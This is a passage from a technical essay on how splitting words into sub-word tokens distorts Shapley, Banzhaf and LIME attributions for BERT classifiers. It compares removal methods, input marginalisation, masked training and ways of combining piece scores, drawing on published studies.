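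The two scores sum to 1.25, although the output only rises from 0 to 1. Banzhaf values don't satisfy the efficiency axiom, and this has two consequences for split words:

- **Two pieces:** the sum always equals the score of the undivided word, whatever the classifier does. In the example, the word stays at 1/2. The split still changes the explanation, because "dull" goes from 1/2 to 3/4.
- **Three or more pieces:** the no-interaction condition is not enough. If the classifier responds only to a complete "unwatchable" and to nothing else in the sentence, the whole word gets 1. Each of its three pieces gets 1/4, because the other two are both visible in a quarter of cases, and they total 3/4.

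LIME itself is equally likely to remove any number of words, from one to all of them, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. Flipping a coin for each word in a text of 30 would almost always remove between 8 and 22 words, whereas LIME removes 1 or 29 as often as 15. Three given pieces of a long text are therefore all visible in about a quarter of LIME's samples before weighting, compared with an eighth under coin flips.

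Mardaoui and Garreau derive a formula for the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. The table shows the formula's results for the crude classifier, assuming a long text. A very wide kernel, meaning a large $\sigma$ in LIME's weighting formula, gives all samples nearly equal weight.

| Method | Whole words: "unwatchable", "dull" | Three pieces: word total, "dull" |
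|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Linear fit, coin flips, no weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.375, 0.875 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.80 |
| LIME, default kernel (approximate) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.36, 0.69 |

At the default width, splitting "unwatchable" barely changes its total score but nearly doubles the score of "dull", so the split would look harmless if we compared only the scores of "unwatchable". The third row would match the second if LIME sampled all coalitions equally. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) checks numerically that, with equal sampling, the weighted fit approaches the Banzhaf values as the kernel widens.

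Mardaoui and Garreau tested a model of the same form. It outputs 1 if a text contains "food" or both "about" and "everything", so "food" corresponds to "dull" and the other two words correspond to the pieces of a word split in two. They ran LIME 100 times with its default settings on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words. The coefficients matched their formula, and "food" received a larger coefficient than "about" or "everything".

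Their analysis leaves out LIME's selection of at most $K$ features. That step could make things worse for a split word. At the default width, each of the three pieces scores only about 0.12, so a piece may not be selected even when the whole word would have been, and its score is then missing from the total. The text version of LIME also removes all copies of a word together. If its features were pieces, the same rule would remove the "un" of "unwatchable" along with the "un" of "unfunny" elsewhere in the review.

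### The axioms do not choose the players

The uniqueness theorem shows that only one rule satisfies the four axioms, but that rule can still give "unwatchable" one score when it is treated as a whole word and a different total when its pieces are scored separately.

But both Shapley explanations satisfy all four. In the game with whole words, the scores are 1/2 and 1/2. They add up to 1, and symmetry requires them to be equal because the two words have the same effect on every coalition. In the game with three pieces, the scores are 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 3/4. They also add up to 1, and symmetry requires the three pieces to be equal. It doesn't require anything of "unwatchable" and "dull", because "unwatchable" is not a player in this game. The theorem takes a list of players and a value function and returns one set of scores. None of its axioms compares a score in one game with a score in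 another. (The Owen value rests on axioms that do refer to groups of players.)

Shapley's theory was designed for games with a given set of players, such as firms in a joint venture, but even there one player can sometimes become several. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) studies a voter who divides their votes between two identities. On a normalised version of the Banzhaf value, the two identities together have at most twice the original voter's power, and in some games far less. The bounds for the corresponding Shapley measure are similar. A tokeniser also splits one word into several players, but it chooses the split by frequency in a body of text, without regard to the classifier or the explanation.

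### Evidence from tables of data

The closest parallel is with tabular data. Many models can't take a category such as "occupation" directly, so developers replace it with several indicator columns, each of which is 1 for one occupation and 0 for the others. Explanation software then scores each column, and users often add up the scores to score occupation. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) show that this sum generally differs from the Shapley value of the original variable, because the indicators change the number of players.

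One test of this used a linear model with one three-valued category and three numerical variables. The model made the same predictions with every encoding, but the summed score of the category often had the opposite sign to its true score, and the scores of the numerical variables changed as well. The errors could be very large for almost all of 1,000 new observations, and they depended on which of two standard encodings the model used.

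Two further studies keep the number of features fixed and change how one of them is represented. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. They then explained one prediction twice without changing the model. With exact ages, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. When they grouped ages into 12 equal-width intervals and replaced each age with the median of its interval, age fell to fifth.

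They also showed that a company could exploit this to hide a model's reliance on age. They searched for interval boundaries that would push age down the ranking while the scores still added up to the predicted class for most people (never fewer than 88%). The study's most striking figure, a shift of up to 20 places, comes from experiments in which they retrained the model for each representation, so it doesn't isolate the effect on the explanation.

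*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) adds a comparison with LIME and a control for random variation. Patel trained a random forest on US census data with 12 features, froze it, and replaced age with the midpoint of its interval, using six different sets of intervals. Patel then used Kernel SHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions in every condition. Both methods give slightly different scores each time they run, so Patel compared the changes in scores with the variation between repeated runs on unchanged data.

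Kernel SHAP's score for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times the variation between runs in all six conditions. LIME's score changed by more than its variation between runs in only two, both with three intervals. LIME's scores varied about seven times as much between runs, which could mask a real effect, so this result doesn't show that LIME is more reliable. Shapley values must also add up to the difference in output, so any change in the prediction must appear in some feature's score, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it.

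The rankings hardly changed for either method. The median rank correlation between explanations with exact and grouped ages never fell below 0.979 (1 would mean the same order), and the typical explanation kept the same three features at the top. Patel reports this as a null result. The sizes of the scores did differ, but someone who only wanted to know which features mattered most would not have noticed.

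### What does not carry over to text

The studies by Hwang and colleagues and by Patel support the idea that SHAP scores depend on how the input is represented, but they don't measure the effect derived above. Age remains a single feature in both studies, so changing its representation never splits a joint effect among more players.

Grouping ages also changes what the model receives. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, grouping ages in front of a frozen model gives exactly the same result as explaining the original model on grouped ages. Some of the change in scores therefore reflects a change in input, since a person of 35 might reach the model as 29. BERT, by contrast, receives the same ten tokens for the full sentence whether the explanation scores words or pieces. The scores differ only because 192 of the 256 coalitions of pieces contain only part of "unwatchable", and none of the 64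 coalitions of words do.

Patel's null result also offers little reassurance about rankings in text. Grouping ages changes one feature out of twelve, usually by a few years, whereas a tokeniser may split several words in the same sentence. In the running example, a single split reverses the order of the two most important words.

Amoukou and colleagues split one feature into several indicator columns, which differ from the pieces of a word. A person has only one occupation, so one visible indicator with the value 1 determines all the others, whereas a visible "un" could belong to thousands of words. The sign changes in their example may therefore be rarer or more common in text. The size of the gap for a real classifier depends on how strongly two or more pieces of a word interact with the words around it and on how the classifier responds to part of a word, and the arithmetic in this section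 relies on assumptions about both.

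## What does the model see when a piece of a word is hidden?

The calculations above assumed a removal method that takes away one piece and disturbs nothing else. No real method does this for BERT, because the network always has to receive some sequence of tokens, and each way of hiding a piece alters that sequence differently. Suppose an explanation hides "##watch" in "The film was unwatchable and dull". Between CLS and SEP, BERT then receives one of the following:

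| Removal method | Input to BERT |
|---|---|
| Deletion | the, film, was, un, ##able, and, dull |
| MASK token | the, film, was, un, MASK, ##able, and, dull |
| PAD token | the, film, was, un, PAD, ##able, and, dull |
| Blocked attention | all eight pieces, but no other position can draw on "##watch" |
| Value from another text | the, film, was, un, little, ##able, and, dull |

Deleting a piece moves the later pieces one position to the left, so BERT adds different position vectors to them. Replacing the piece with [MASK] keeps the later pieces in place and marks where the hidden piece was. Replacing it with [PAD] also keeps them in place, but a [PAD] in the middle of a sentence, with attention switched on, contributes a vector that BERT never learned to use.

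Blocking attention changes one entry of the attention mask from 1 to 0 and leaves the text unchanged. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) introduced it as a removal method. The token at a blocked position doesn't matter, so a PAD token with attention switched off has the same effect. The gap is still detectable in principle, because the visible position vectors skip from the fourth piece to the sixth.

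The last row is the earlier Kernel SHAP example, and IME draws its values in the same way. Hiding "un" instead replaces it with "funny" from the other review, "A warm and funny little gem", so BERT receives funny, ##watch, ##able, which spells "funnywatchable". More careful replacements also disturb the input. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) swapped tokens for their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary of a BERT film-review classifier, and rarer tokens produced larger shifts in the input vectors.

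### Leftover letters can become different tokens

Deleting "##watch" leaves "un" and "##able", which together spell "unable". If the software passes these two pieces straight to BERT, the network receives an unusual split of a common word. If it first rebuilds the text as a string, the tokeniser runs again on "The film was unable and dull" and, assuming its vocabulary contains "unable", returns that word as a single token. Because of this *retokenisation*, BERT receives neither of the pieces the coalition was supposed to contain, but the explanation still attributes the effect of "unable" on the output to both of them.

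Deleting "un" instead leaves "##watch" and "##able" directly after "was". The "##" marks them as a continuation of that word, so BERT receives something like "waswatchable". A rebuilt string that keeps the original spaces would read "The film was watchable and dull". The tokeniser might split "watchable" into "watch" and "##able", which would change "##watch" as well as removing "un". The new sentence is also grammatical, and more favourable to the film. A large score for "un" would be reasonable, since it measures the difference between "unwatchable" and "watchable". A score for "##watch" based on the comparison with "unable" is much harder to interpret.

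The SHAP library's text masker returns a string by default, although it can return token numbers instead. According to SHAP's documentation, it replaces hidden tokens with the tokeniser's mask token, or with "..." if the tokeniser has none. BERT's tokeniser has one. In SHAP's *text plot* tutorial, the prediction function tokenises these strings again. If "##watch" is hidden in "unwatchable", the string contains "un", the mask token and "able". BERT's tokeniser treats the mask token as a separate unit, so the letters after it start a new word. Hiding "##watch" therefore also changes the next piece from "##able" to "able".

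Another setting, which defaults to "auto", can merge consecutive hidden tokens into a single mask token. For models that generate text, SHAP's code turns merging on and uses "..." as the placeholder. The setting determines whether hiding all three pieces of "unwatchable" produces one MASK or three. Three MASKs show how many pieces are missing, which is a clue because only rare words have three pieces. One MASK removes that clue but shifts the position of every token after it. If "and dull" is hidden too, a single MASK replaces five pieces.

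Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, gives the model token IDs rather than a rebuilt string, so the text isn't tokenised again. The remaining pieces therefore stay the same tokens, even when they no longer spell anything.

Two studies give some idea of how much an unusual split matters when no letters are hidden. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested chat models on ordinary English text split at random in ways they had not seen in training. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Models without instruction tuning did much worse and often replied with misspelt nonsense, although some of their answers still reflected the question. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) ran a similar test in 27 languages. Average losses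 ranged from about 10% for Gemma-3-12B to about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, and were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already splits into many pieces.

It is unclear what this implies for a BERT classifier. Zheng and colleagues found that performance fell more on multiple-choice questions, the closest of their tasks to classification, than on short-answer questions, whereas Ghosh and Jyothi found the opposite. Hiding a piece and then retokenising is also a harsher test, because some of the letters are missing.

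### How often does a word end up in fragments?

Hiding pieces produces broken words in a large share of the coalitions. If a method hides each piece independently with probability 1/2, all $k$ pieces of a word are visible with probability $2^{-k}$, all are hidden with the same probability, and BERT receives a fragment in every other case. The Shapley value uses different weights. To score "dull", it averages over the coalitions of features that come before "dull" in a random order. All $k$ pieces of "unwatchable" come before "dull" with probability $1/(k+1)$, and none do with the same probability, so BERT receives a fragment with probability $(k-1)/(k+1)$.

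| Pieces in the word | Independent hiding: intact, broken | Shapley weighting: intact, broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/8, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/32, 15/16 | 1/6, 2/3 |

Half of the evidence behind the Shapley score of "dull", which the tokeniser left whole, comes from sentences where "unwatchable" is broken. The problem is worse when each piece is hidden independently, and in a text with three words split like "unwatchable", only one coalition in 64 leaves none of them broken.

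### Has BERT met such text before?

In one respect, a partly hidden word is familiar input for the original BERT. Its pre-training replaces about 12% of all pieces with MASK (80% of the 15% it selects), and because it selects pieces individually, it often hides only part of a word. If the choices were independent, a three-piece word would have some but not all of its pieces masked about 32% of the time ($1 - 0.88^3 - 0.12^3$), and all three masked only about 0.2% of the time. Inputs like "un, MASK, ##able" are therefore much more common in pre-training than three MASKs in place of the whole word.

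Google later released versions of BERT trained with *whole-word masking*, which selects all the pieces of a word together because the remaining pieces had made the prediction task too easy. The 80% rule still applies to each piece separately. By the same arithmetic, about 8% of three-piece words appear fully masked. The kind of hiding that was more common in training therefore depends on which version of BERT the developer started from.

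The classifier being explained was fine-tuned on text with no MASK tokens. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) left MASK out of their comparison in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* for this reason. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) expect fine-tuning to make a model forget much of what it learned about MASK in pre-training. They also point out that pre-training hides only a small share of each text, while tests of explanations hide anywhere from none to all of it.

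Hase and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer fine-tunes BERT to classify single words as positive or negative. Hiding the only word always produces the same input, a lone MASK, and every attribution depends on the model's output for it. The training data doesn't determine that output, so it may depend on the random starting weights. Hase and colleagues call such explanations *socially misaligned* because people expect them to reflect what the model learned from data, but they partly reflect random factors in training.

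### How a model puts a word together

A classifier's reaction to a fragment should also depend on how the network combines pieces into words. Researchers call this process *detokenisation*, a term that *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces to Elhage and colleagues in 2022. They hypothesised that the early layers map the pieces of a word to a representation of its meaning.

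Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this with words that a model normally reads as one token. They split each word and measured how closely the model's internal vector at the last piece, near the end of the computation, matched its vector for the unsplit word. Llama 2 7B handles "ad" plus "vanced" well, but it continues "advance" plus "d" with "raft" or "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word. The model's most likely next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time among the fifth of words with the closest match, and 24% of the time among the fifth with the weakest match.

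Busigin and Pinter then copied internal activations from successful splits into failed ones to find which parts of the network were responsible for the success. In an early layer, attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward part of that layer combines the signal with the last piece's own vector. In longer words, the middle pieces relay the signal. When they corrupted the activations at all middle positions, the match at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

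If BERT works similarly, the pieces of a word are not interchangeable. Hiding "##watch" would remove its letters and also weaken the link between "un" and "##able", while blocking attention to "##able" could cut the rest of the network off from the position where the pieces are combined. This is speculative, because Busigin and Pinter studied left-to-right models, where only the last piece can attend to all the others, whereas every position in BERT can attend to every other. They also had to exclude words that the tokeniser always splits, which have no unsplit version for comparison, and those are the words that cause the difficulty here.

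Partial words can also have usable representations. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) finds that models tend to build up progressively longer beginnings of a word before the whole word. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes models' tolerance of text split into single characters to a similar recovery of words inside the network. The classifier in the earlier examples, which ignores "unwatchable" unless all three pieces are present, is therefore probably stricter than real models.

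### Filling the gap with a language model

Another approach is to avoid damaged text altogether. Kim and colleagues use the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." to illustrate the problem. A classifier gives it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with PAD lowers this to 0.890, so the comma seems to matter, although it contains no information about the film.

Their remedy, *input marginalisation*, replaces the hidden token with every candidate that could plausibly stand there and averages the classifier's outputs:

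$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{\tilde{x} \in V} p(\tilde{x} \mid x_{-i})\; p(y \mid x_{-i}, \tilde{x})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $y$ is the predicted class. A pre-trained BERT supplies the weights $p(\tilde{x} \mid x_{-i})$ by predicting the token behind a MASK, and the classifier supplies the second factor. In the example, the second factor is 0.977 when "a" replaces the comma and 0.457 when "not" does, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. The attribution is the log-odds of the original output minus the log-odds of this average. To save time, the method skips candidates with a BERT probability below 0.00001.

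Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, proposed nearly the same method in the same year and listed subword tokens among the units it could score. They argued that replacements should depend on the whole context, whereas earlier work on images drew them independently of it. Their experiments showed that the resulting scores differ from those for deletion (the average correlation was 0.52 on film reviews), but did not show that they are better.

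Kim and colleagues claimed that input marginalisation was an improvement. They replaced the highest-scored tokens of 700 film reviews one by one with tokens sampled from BERT, up to a fifth of each text, and recorded how quickly the predicted probability fell. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for PAD. Input marginalisation also gave smaller average scores to words that human annotators had labelled neutral, 0.053 compared with 0.175 for PAD.

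### The rebuttal

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced the first result and then showed that it depended on the test. Input marginalisation uses BERT to replace words, and so did the test. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison with a test that deletes words, and added plain deletion as a competing method:

| Test on film reviews (lower is better) | Input marginalisation | Deletion |
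|---|---|---|
| Words replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way it does. This undermines many comparisons of removal methods, because the usual measures of faithfulness must also use some method to remove words.

Pham and colleagues therefore used other tests. In one, they removed the highest-scored tenth of the words from every training and test example, then trained new classifiers on what was left and measured their accuracy. Accuracy should fall furthest when the explanation has found the words that matter. It fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with deletion scores and to 76.2% with input marginalisation, compared with 89.2% when random words were removed. The two methods did not differ significantly when larger shares were removed or when BERT filled the gaps. Deletion also agreed better overall with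 the words people had highlighted, although input marginalisation had higher precision on film reviews.

They give two reasons why realistic replacements didn't help. The first is that deleting one token does little damage, lowering the classifiers' accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points across three data sets. LIME removes about half of the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16.4 to 25.7 points. In line with this, filling LIME's gaps with BERT's suggestions slightly but consistently improved its scores in the retraining tests, though not its agreement with human highlights.

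The second reason is more serious for split words. In "it is a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.979 when that word is hidden. The average in the formula then consists almost entirely of the classifier's output for the original sentence, so the attribution is close to zero however much the classifier relies on "stepping". Scores for such words stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer. BERT's top prediction was the original token 49% to 65% of the time.

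Whether this counts as a flaw depends on what an attribution should measure. Harbecke and Alt describe it as the value of the information a unit adds, and a word that is predictable from its context adds almost none. But someone who wants to know which words the classifier relies on would get the wrong answer. The randomisation test suggests that for predictable words, the scores mostly reflect BERT's predictions.

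### Do the remaining pieces give the hidden one away?

The pieces of a word are often strong clues to each other, so we might expect them to score close to zero for the same reason as "stepping".

BERT can predict a hidden piece from the rest of the word. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, provide good evidence for this. A common way to score a sentence's likelihood with BERT is to mask each token in turn and add up the log probabilities it assigns to the original tokens. Kauf and Ivanova showed that this inflates the scores of words missing from the vocabulary, because the word's other pieces stay visible while BERT predicts one of them. Their correction also masks the later pieces of the same word. How easy a piece is to predict varies from word to word. With "puppet" visible, "##eer" should be fairly easy, but many stems fit between "un" and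 "##able".

The second step is from predictability to the score, and for input marginalisation it follows directly from the formula. Let $q$ be the probability that BERT assigns to the original piece, and $r$ the classifier's average output for the other candidates. Measured in probabilities, the score is

$$f(x) - \bigl[q\,f(x) + (1-q)\,r\bigr] = (1-q)\,\bigl(f(x) - r\bigr)$$

If $f(x) = 0.96$ and $r = 0.60$ (an invented value), the piece scores 0.288 when $q = 0.2$ but only 0.036 when $q = 0.9$. When every piece is easy to predict from the others, their scores and the sum of those scores are near zero, even if the whole word decides the prediction. Hiding all the pieces at once avoids this, and Kim and colleagues give a version of the formula for several tokens. But that version replaces three hidden tokens with three others, so "good" could replace "unwatchable" only alongside two more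 tokens.

The second step is uncertain for the other removal methods. With a MASK in the gap, a classifier might restore "##watch" internally, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train it to do so. Deletion doesn't even mark the gap. None of these studies measured the effect separately for pieces of split words.

Restoration also matters less for Shapley values than for leave-one-out scores. Suppose the classifier recognises "unwatchable" from any two of its three pieces and ignores the rest of the sentence. Hiding one piece changes nothing, so all three leave-one-out scores are zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever piece is added second raises the output, so each piece scores 1/3 and the word gets its full credit.

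This changes the earlier result for a classifier that responds to "dull" or "unwatchable". If the classifier needs $t$ of the word's three pieces, "dull" gets credit whenever fewer than $t$ of them come before it, which happens with probability $t/4$:

| Pieces needed to recognise "unwatchable" | Total for "unwatchable" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| any two | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| any one | 3/4 | 1/4 |

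With any two pieces, the scores exactly match those for whole words. So partial restoration can cancel the distortion that splitting causes, but only by luck. The gap between a word's total and its score as a single feature depends on how the classifier handles fragments, which the removal method influences.

### Which removal method disturbs the classifier least?

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding tokens from BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. They trained ten copies of each model on two tasks, one using film reviews and the other sentence pairs, then hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured the drop in accuracy. Because every method hid the same tokens, the researchers attributed any difference in accuracy to how unusual the resulting text was for the model.

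Blocked attention and MASK did best. Deletion lost up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocked attention for RoBERTa on film reviews. Replacing a token's vector with zeros lost up to 10.5 points more than MASK for BERT. Marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it is designed to produce natural text.

But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unusual a text is. If BERT fills the gap in "The film was … and dull" with "funny", the sentence is normal English, but the evidence has changed and the classifier may well change its answer. Misleading replacements could therefore partly explain the poor result for marginalisation. The ranking of the other methods is easier to trust because none of them adds new words. That ranking contradicts Kim and colleagues' reason for leaving MASK out. Although fine-tuning never includes the token,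 enough of the pre-training seems to survive for MASK to work better than most alternatives.

### Training the classifier on masked text

Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with most of its tokens hidden at random and the label unchanged. After this training, the differences between removal methods nearly disappeared. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average over six data sets, while accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points.

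The new classifiers also looked harder to explain. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted probability when the top-scored features are removed, so higher is better. LIME's comprehensiveness on a set of yes/no questions fell from 52.0 points with ordinary training to 36.3 with the new classifiers. Hase and colleagues conclude that damaged text had inflated the earlier scores, because a model's confidence is easier to raise or lower with inputs it wasn't trained to handle.

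In 2024, Madsen and colleagues extended the method by leaving half of each training batch intact and masking a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. Across 16 data sets, RoBERTa's performance on unmasked text did not fall on average, although training took longer and sometimes failed on two synthetic tasks. When every token was masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the specially trained ones did about as well as that guess, as they should with no information. In a statistical test of the networks' internal activations, masked text was consistently within the normal range only after the special training.

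In these models, explanations that hide tokens were the most faithful. Madsen and colleagues measured how much faster accuracy falls when the tokens an explanation ranks as most important are masked than when random tokens are. On film reviews, leave-one-out scored 51.6 and the best gradient-based method scored 31.8. They didn't make the same comparison on ordinary classifiers, where they consider the measure invalid, so their results don't show how much of the faithfulness is due to the training.

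This kind of training makes word fragments familiar to the model, since random masking often hides part of a word. It also changes what the scores mean, because a classifier that has to predict the label from incomplete text learns to use whatever clues remain, and its output moves towards the expected output given the visible tokens. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that with this version of $v$, a feature can receive credit even if the model never uses it. The remedy also requires access to the training process, which IME, LIME and SHAP were designed to do without. If a developer retrains a copy of a deployed classifier just to explain it, the attributions apply to the copy rather than to the deployed classifier.

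## Should pieces be scored and combined, or whole words hidden at once?

Even if a classifier handles fragments well, an explanation by pieces gives "unwatchable" three scores, and most readers want one. In the Hugging Face forum post *Doubts about the tokenization strategy and the explanation of models through SHAP*, a developer reports that SHAP highlights word pieces when it explains a BERT classifier, but that their boss wants it to highlight words. The developer could score the pieces and combine the results, or hide all the pieces of a word together and score only the whole word.

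### Sum, mean and signed maximum

Suppose an explanation gives the three pieces of "unwatchable" the scores +0.6, −0.1 and +0.1. Their sum is 0.6 and their mean is 0.2. The signed maximum, which is the score furthest from zero with its sign kept, is also 0.6, but it matches the sum only because −0.1 and +0.1 cancel. Other scores separate the rules more clearly:

| Scores of the pieces | Sum | Mean | Signed maximum |
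|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| +0.6, −0.5, +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Only the sum preserves the Shapley total, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. In the first row, using the mean leaves 0.4 of the change in output out of the explanation.

The mean also penalises words with many pieces. If "dull" is a single piece with a score of 0.3, it ranks above "unwatchable" with a mean of 0.2, although the pieces of "unwatchable" contributed twice as much in total. The words that tokenisers split are mostly rare, so the mean systematically lowers the ranking of rare words.

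The signed maximum discards opposing evidence, such as the −0.5 in the second row. It can also be unstable. If two pieces score +0.31 and −0.30, a small sampling error can change the word from evidence for the prediction to evidence against it.

The sum can still misstate the score of a single word, as the earlier examples showed, but the other two rules do worse. For the classifier that responds to "dull" or to enough pieces of "unwatchable", the word's scores are:

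| Pieces needed | Score of each piece | Sum | Mean or signed maximum | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/2 |
| any two | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| any one | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The mean and the signed maximum are too low in every row, even where the sum is right.

### Which rules have researchers used?

Researchers have used all three rules, usually for reasons specific to their task. The studies of news bias and unsafe prompts described earlier used the sum because it keeps the scores additive.

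Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, replaced a few words of a text with near-synonyms and measured how much the explanation changed. A new word can have a different number of pieces from the old one, which makes the two lists of scores different lengths, so they needed one score per word. They tried the mean and the signed maximum on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and chose the signed maximum because they found that pieces with opposite signs, which they describe as uncommon, "diluted" the word's score under the mean. They mainly compared how the explanations ranked the words, so it didn't matter much that the scores no longer added up.

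But a diluted score may be correct. If "##watch" and "##able" count slightly in a film's favour and "un" counts strongly against it, the word's net effect is smaller than the score of "un". The signed maximum would give the whole word the score of its strongest piece.

Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, averaged token scores to find the most important words in Polish texts. They wanted to misspell those words and see whether language models still gave the right answer. Averaging prevents a word from gaining importance just because it has more pieces, but it doesn't make the score independent of how the tokeniser splits the word, as they suggest it does. A word with a total of 0.6 gets 0.6 if the tokeniser leaves it whole and 0.2 if it splits the word in three. They left punctuation tokens out of the average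 so that a word's score would reflect its meaning. This matters more for a mean than for a sum. If "dull" scores 0.50 and the full stop attached to it scores 0.02, the mean is 0.26 and the sum is 0.52.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) gives each word the highest signed score among its pieces, so pieces of −0.6 and +0.1 would give the word +0.1. This rule makes some sense for the paper's comparison with words that people had marked as important, because a word counts as highlighted if any of its pieces does. The rule is a poor choice for showing how strongly, or in which direction, a word affected the output.

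### Languages whose words split into many pieces

If combining pieces distorts explanations, the distortion should be greatest in languages that the tokeniser splits heavily. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) gives the most direct evidence. A multilingual model shares its vocabulary among about a hundred languages, so it splits more words than a monolingual one. For example, the multilingual BERT tokeniser splits the Spanish word "desagradable" (unpleasant) into desa, ##grada and ##ble, whereas a Spanish BERT keeps it whole. XLM-R (a multilingual version of RoBERTa) splits 26.1% of English words, compared with 7.6% for RoBERTa.

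Zhao and Aletras compared multilingual and monolingual models in English, Spanish and French. The more a multilingual model split words compared with the monolingual model, the less faithful its explanations were relative to the monolingual model's, with correlations between −0.79 and −0.91. But these correlations come from six comparisons, and the three with the most additional splitting all involve XLM-R. Other differences between XLM-R and the other models, such as its size, could produce the same pattern.

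Their follow-up experiment, which gave XLM-R the tokeniser of a French RoBERTa and kept the rest of its pre-trained network, is more convincing. On a scale where randomly assigned scores get 1, comprehensiveness averaged over five explanation methods rose from 1.06 to 1.37, most of the way to the French model's 1.51. But a softer version of the measure, which perturbs every token in proportion to its score instead of removing a fixed share, gave about 1.1 for all three models. Part of the gap may therefore come from how comprehensiveness is measured.

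Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found no such pattern. They kept the top-scored fifth of the tokens and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random fifth. For GPT-2, the top-scored tokens did better in 66% of comparisons in Hindi, where the tokeniser expands the text 8.1-fold, but in only 15.8% in French, where the expansion is 1.8-fold. The texts also differed between languages, which clearly affected the results, since the figure for French translations of English film reviews was 37.6%. They accept that splitting a word spreads its score thinly over the pieces, but treat this as one factor among several.

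Both studies used explanations based on attention or gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input), not on hiding features. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, included LIME, Shapley sampling and leave-one-out, which do hide features. They explained English sentences and their translations with the same model and checked whether matching words got similar scores. Agreement was lower for Thai, Swahili and Urdu than for four European languages, but it also correlated with the model's task performance in each language (0.83). Heavy splitting and weaker performance tend to occur together, and this design can't separate their effects.

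### Hiding a whole word

Gradient and attention methods produce a score for every token, so their users have to combine these scores to get one for a whole word. Perturbation methods don't need this step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to score sentences, but notes that a perturbation method could hide the sentence directly. A perturbation method could hide a whole word in the same way.

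The method needs a map from each word to its positions in the token sequence. In the running example, the fourth word corresponds to pieces 4, 5 and 6, and the fifth word to piece 7. If $T_w$ is the set of pieces of word $w$, the value of a coalition $S$ of words is

$$v_{\text{word}}(S) = v\Bigl(\bigcup_{w \in S} T_w\Bigr)$$

A piece is visible exactly when its word is in $S$, so no coalition contains only part of a word. The full and empty coalitions are the same as before, so the word scores add up to the same total as the piece scores, though they divide it differently.

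Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, give some examples of how much the division can change in a real language model. DePass doesn't hide anything. It separates the vectors inside the network into one component per input token and tracks how much each contributes to the output. To score a word, it treats the word's pieces as one component from the start. For the prompts "Catalonia belongs to the continent of" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieus is", the results were:

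| Word | Sum of its pieces | Scored as one component |
|---|---|---|
| Catalonia (two pieces) | 7.43 | 6.38 |
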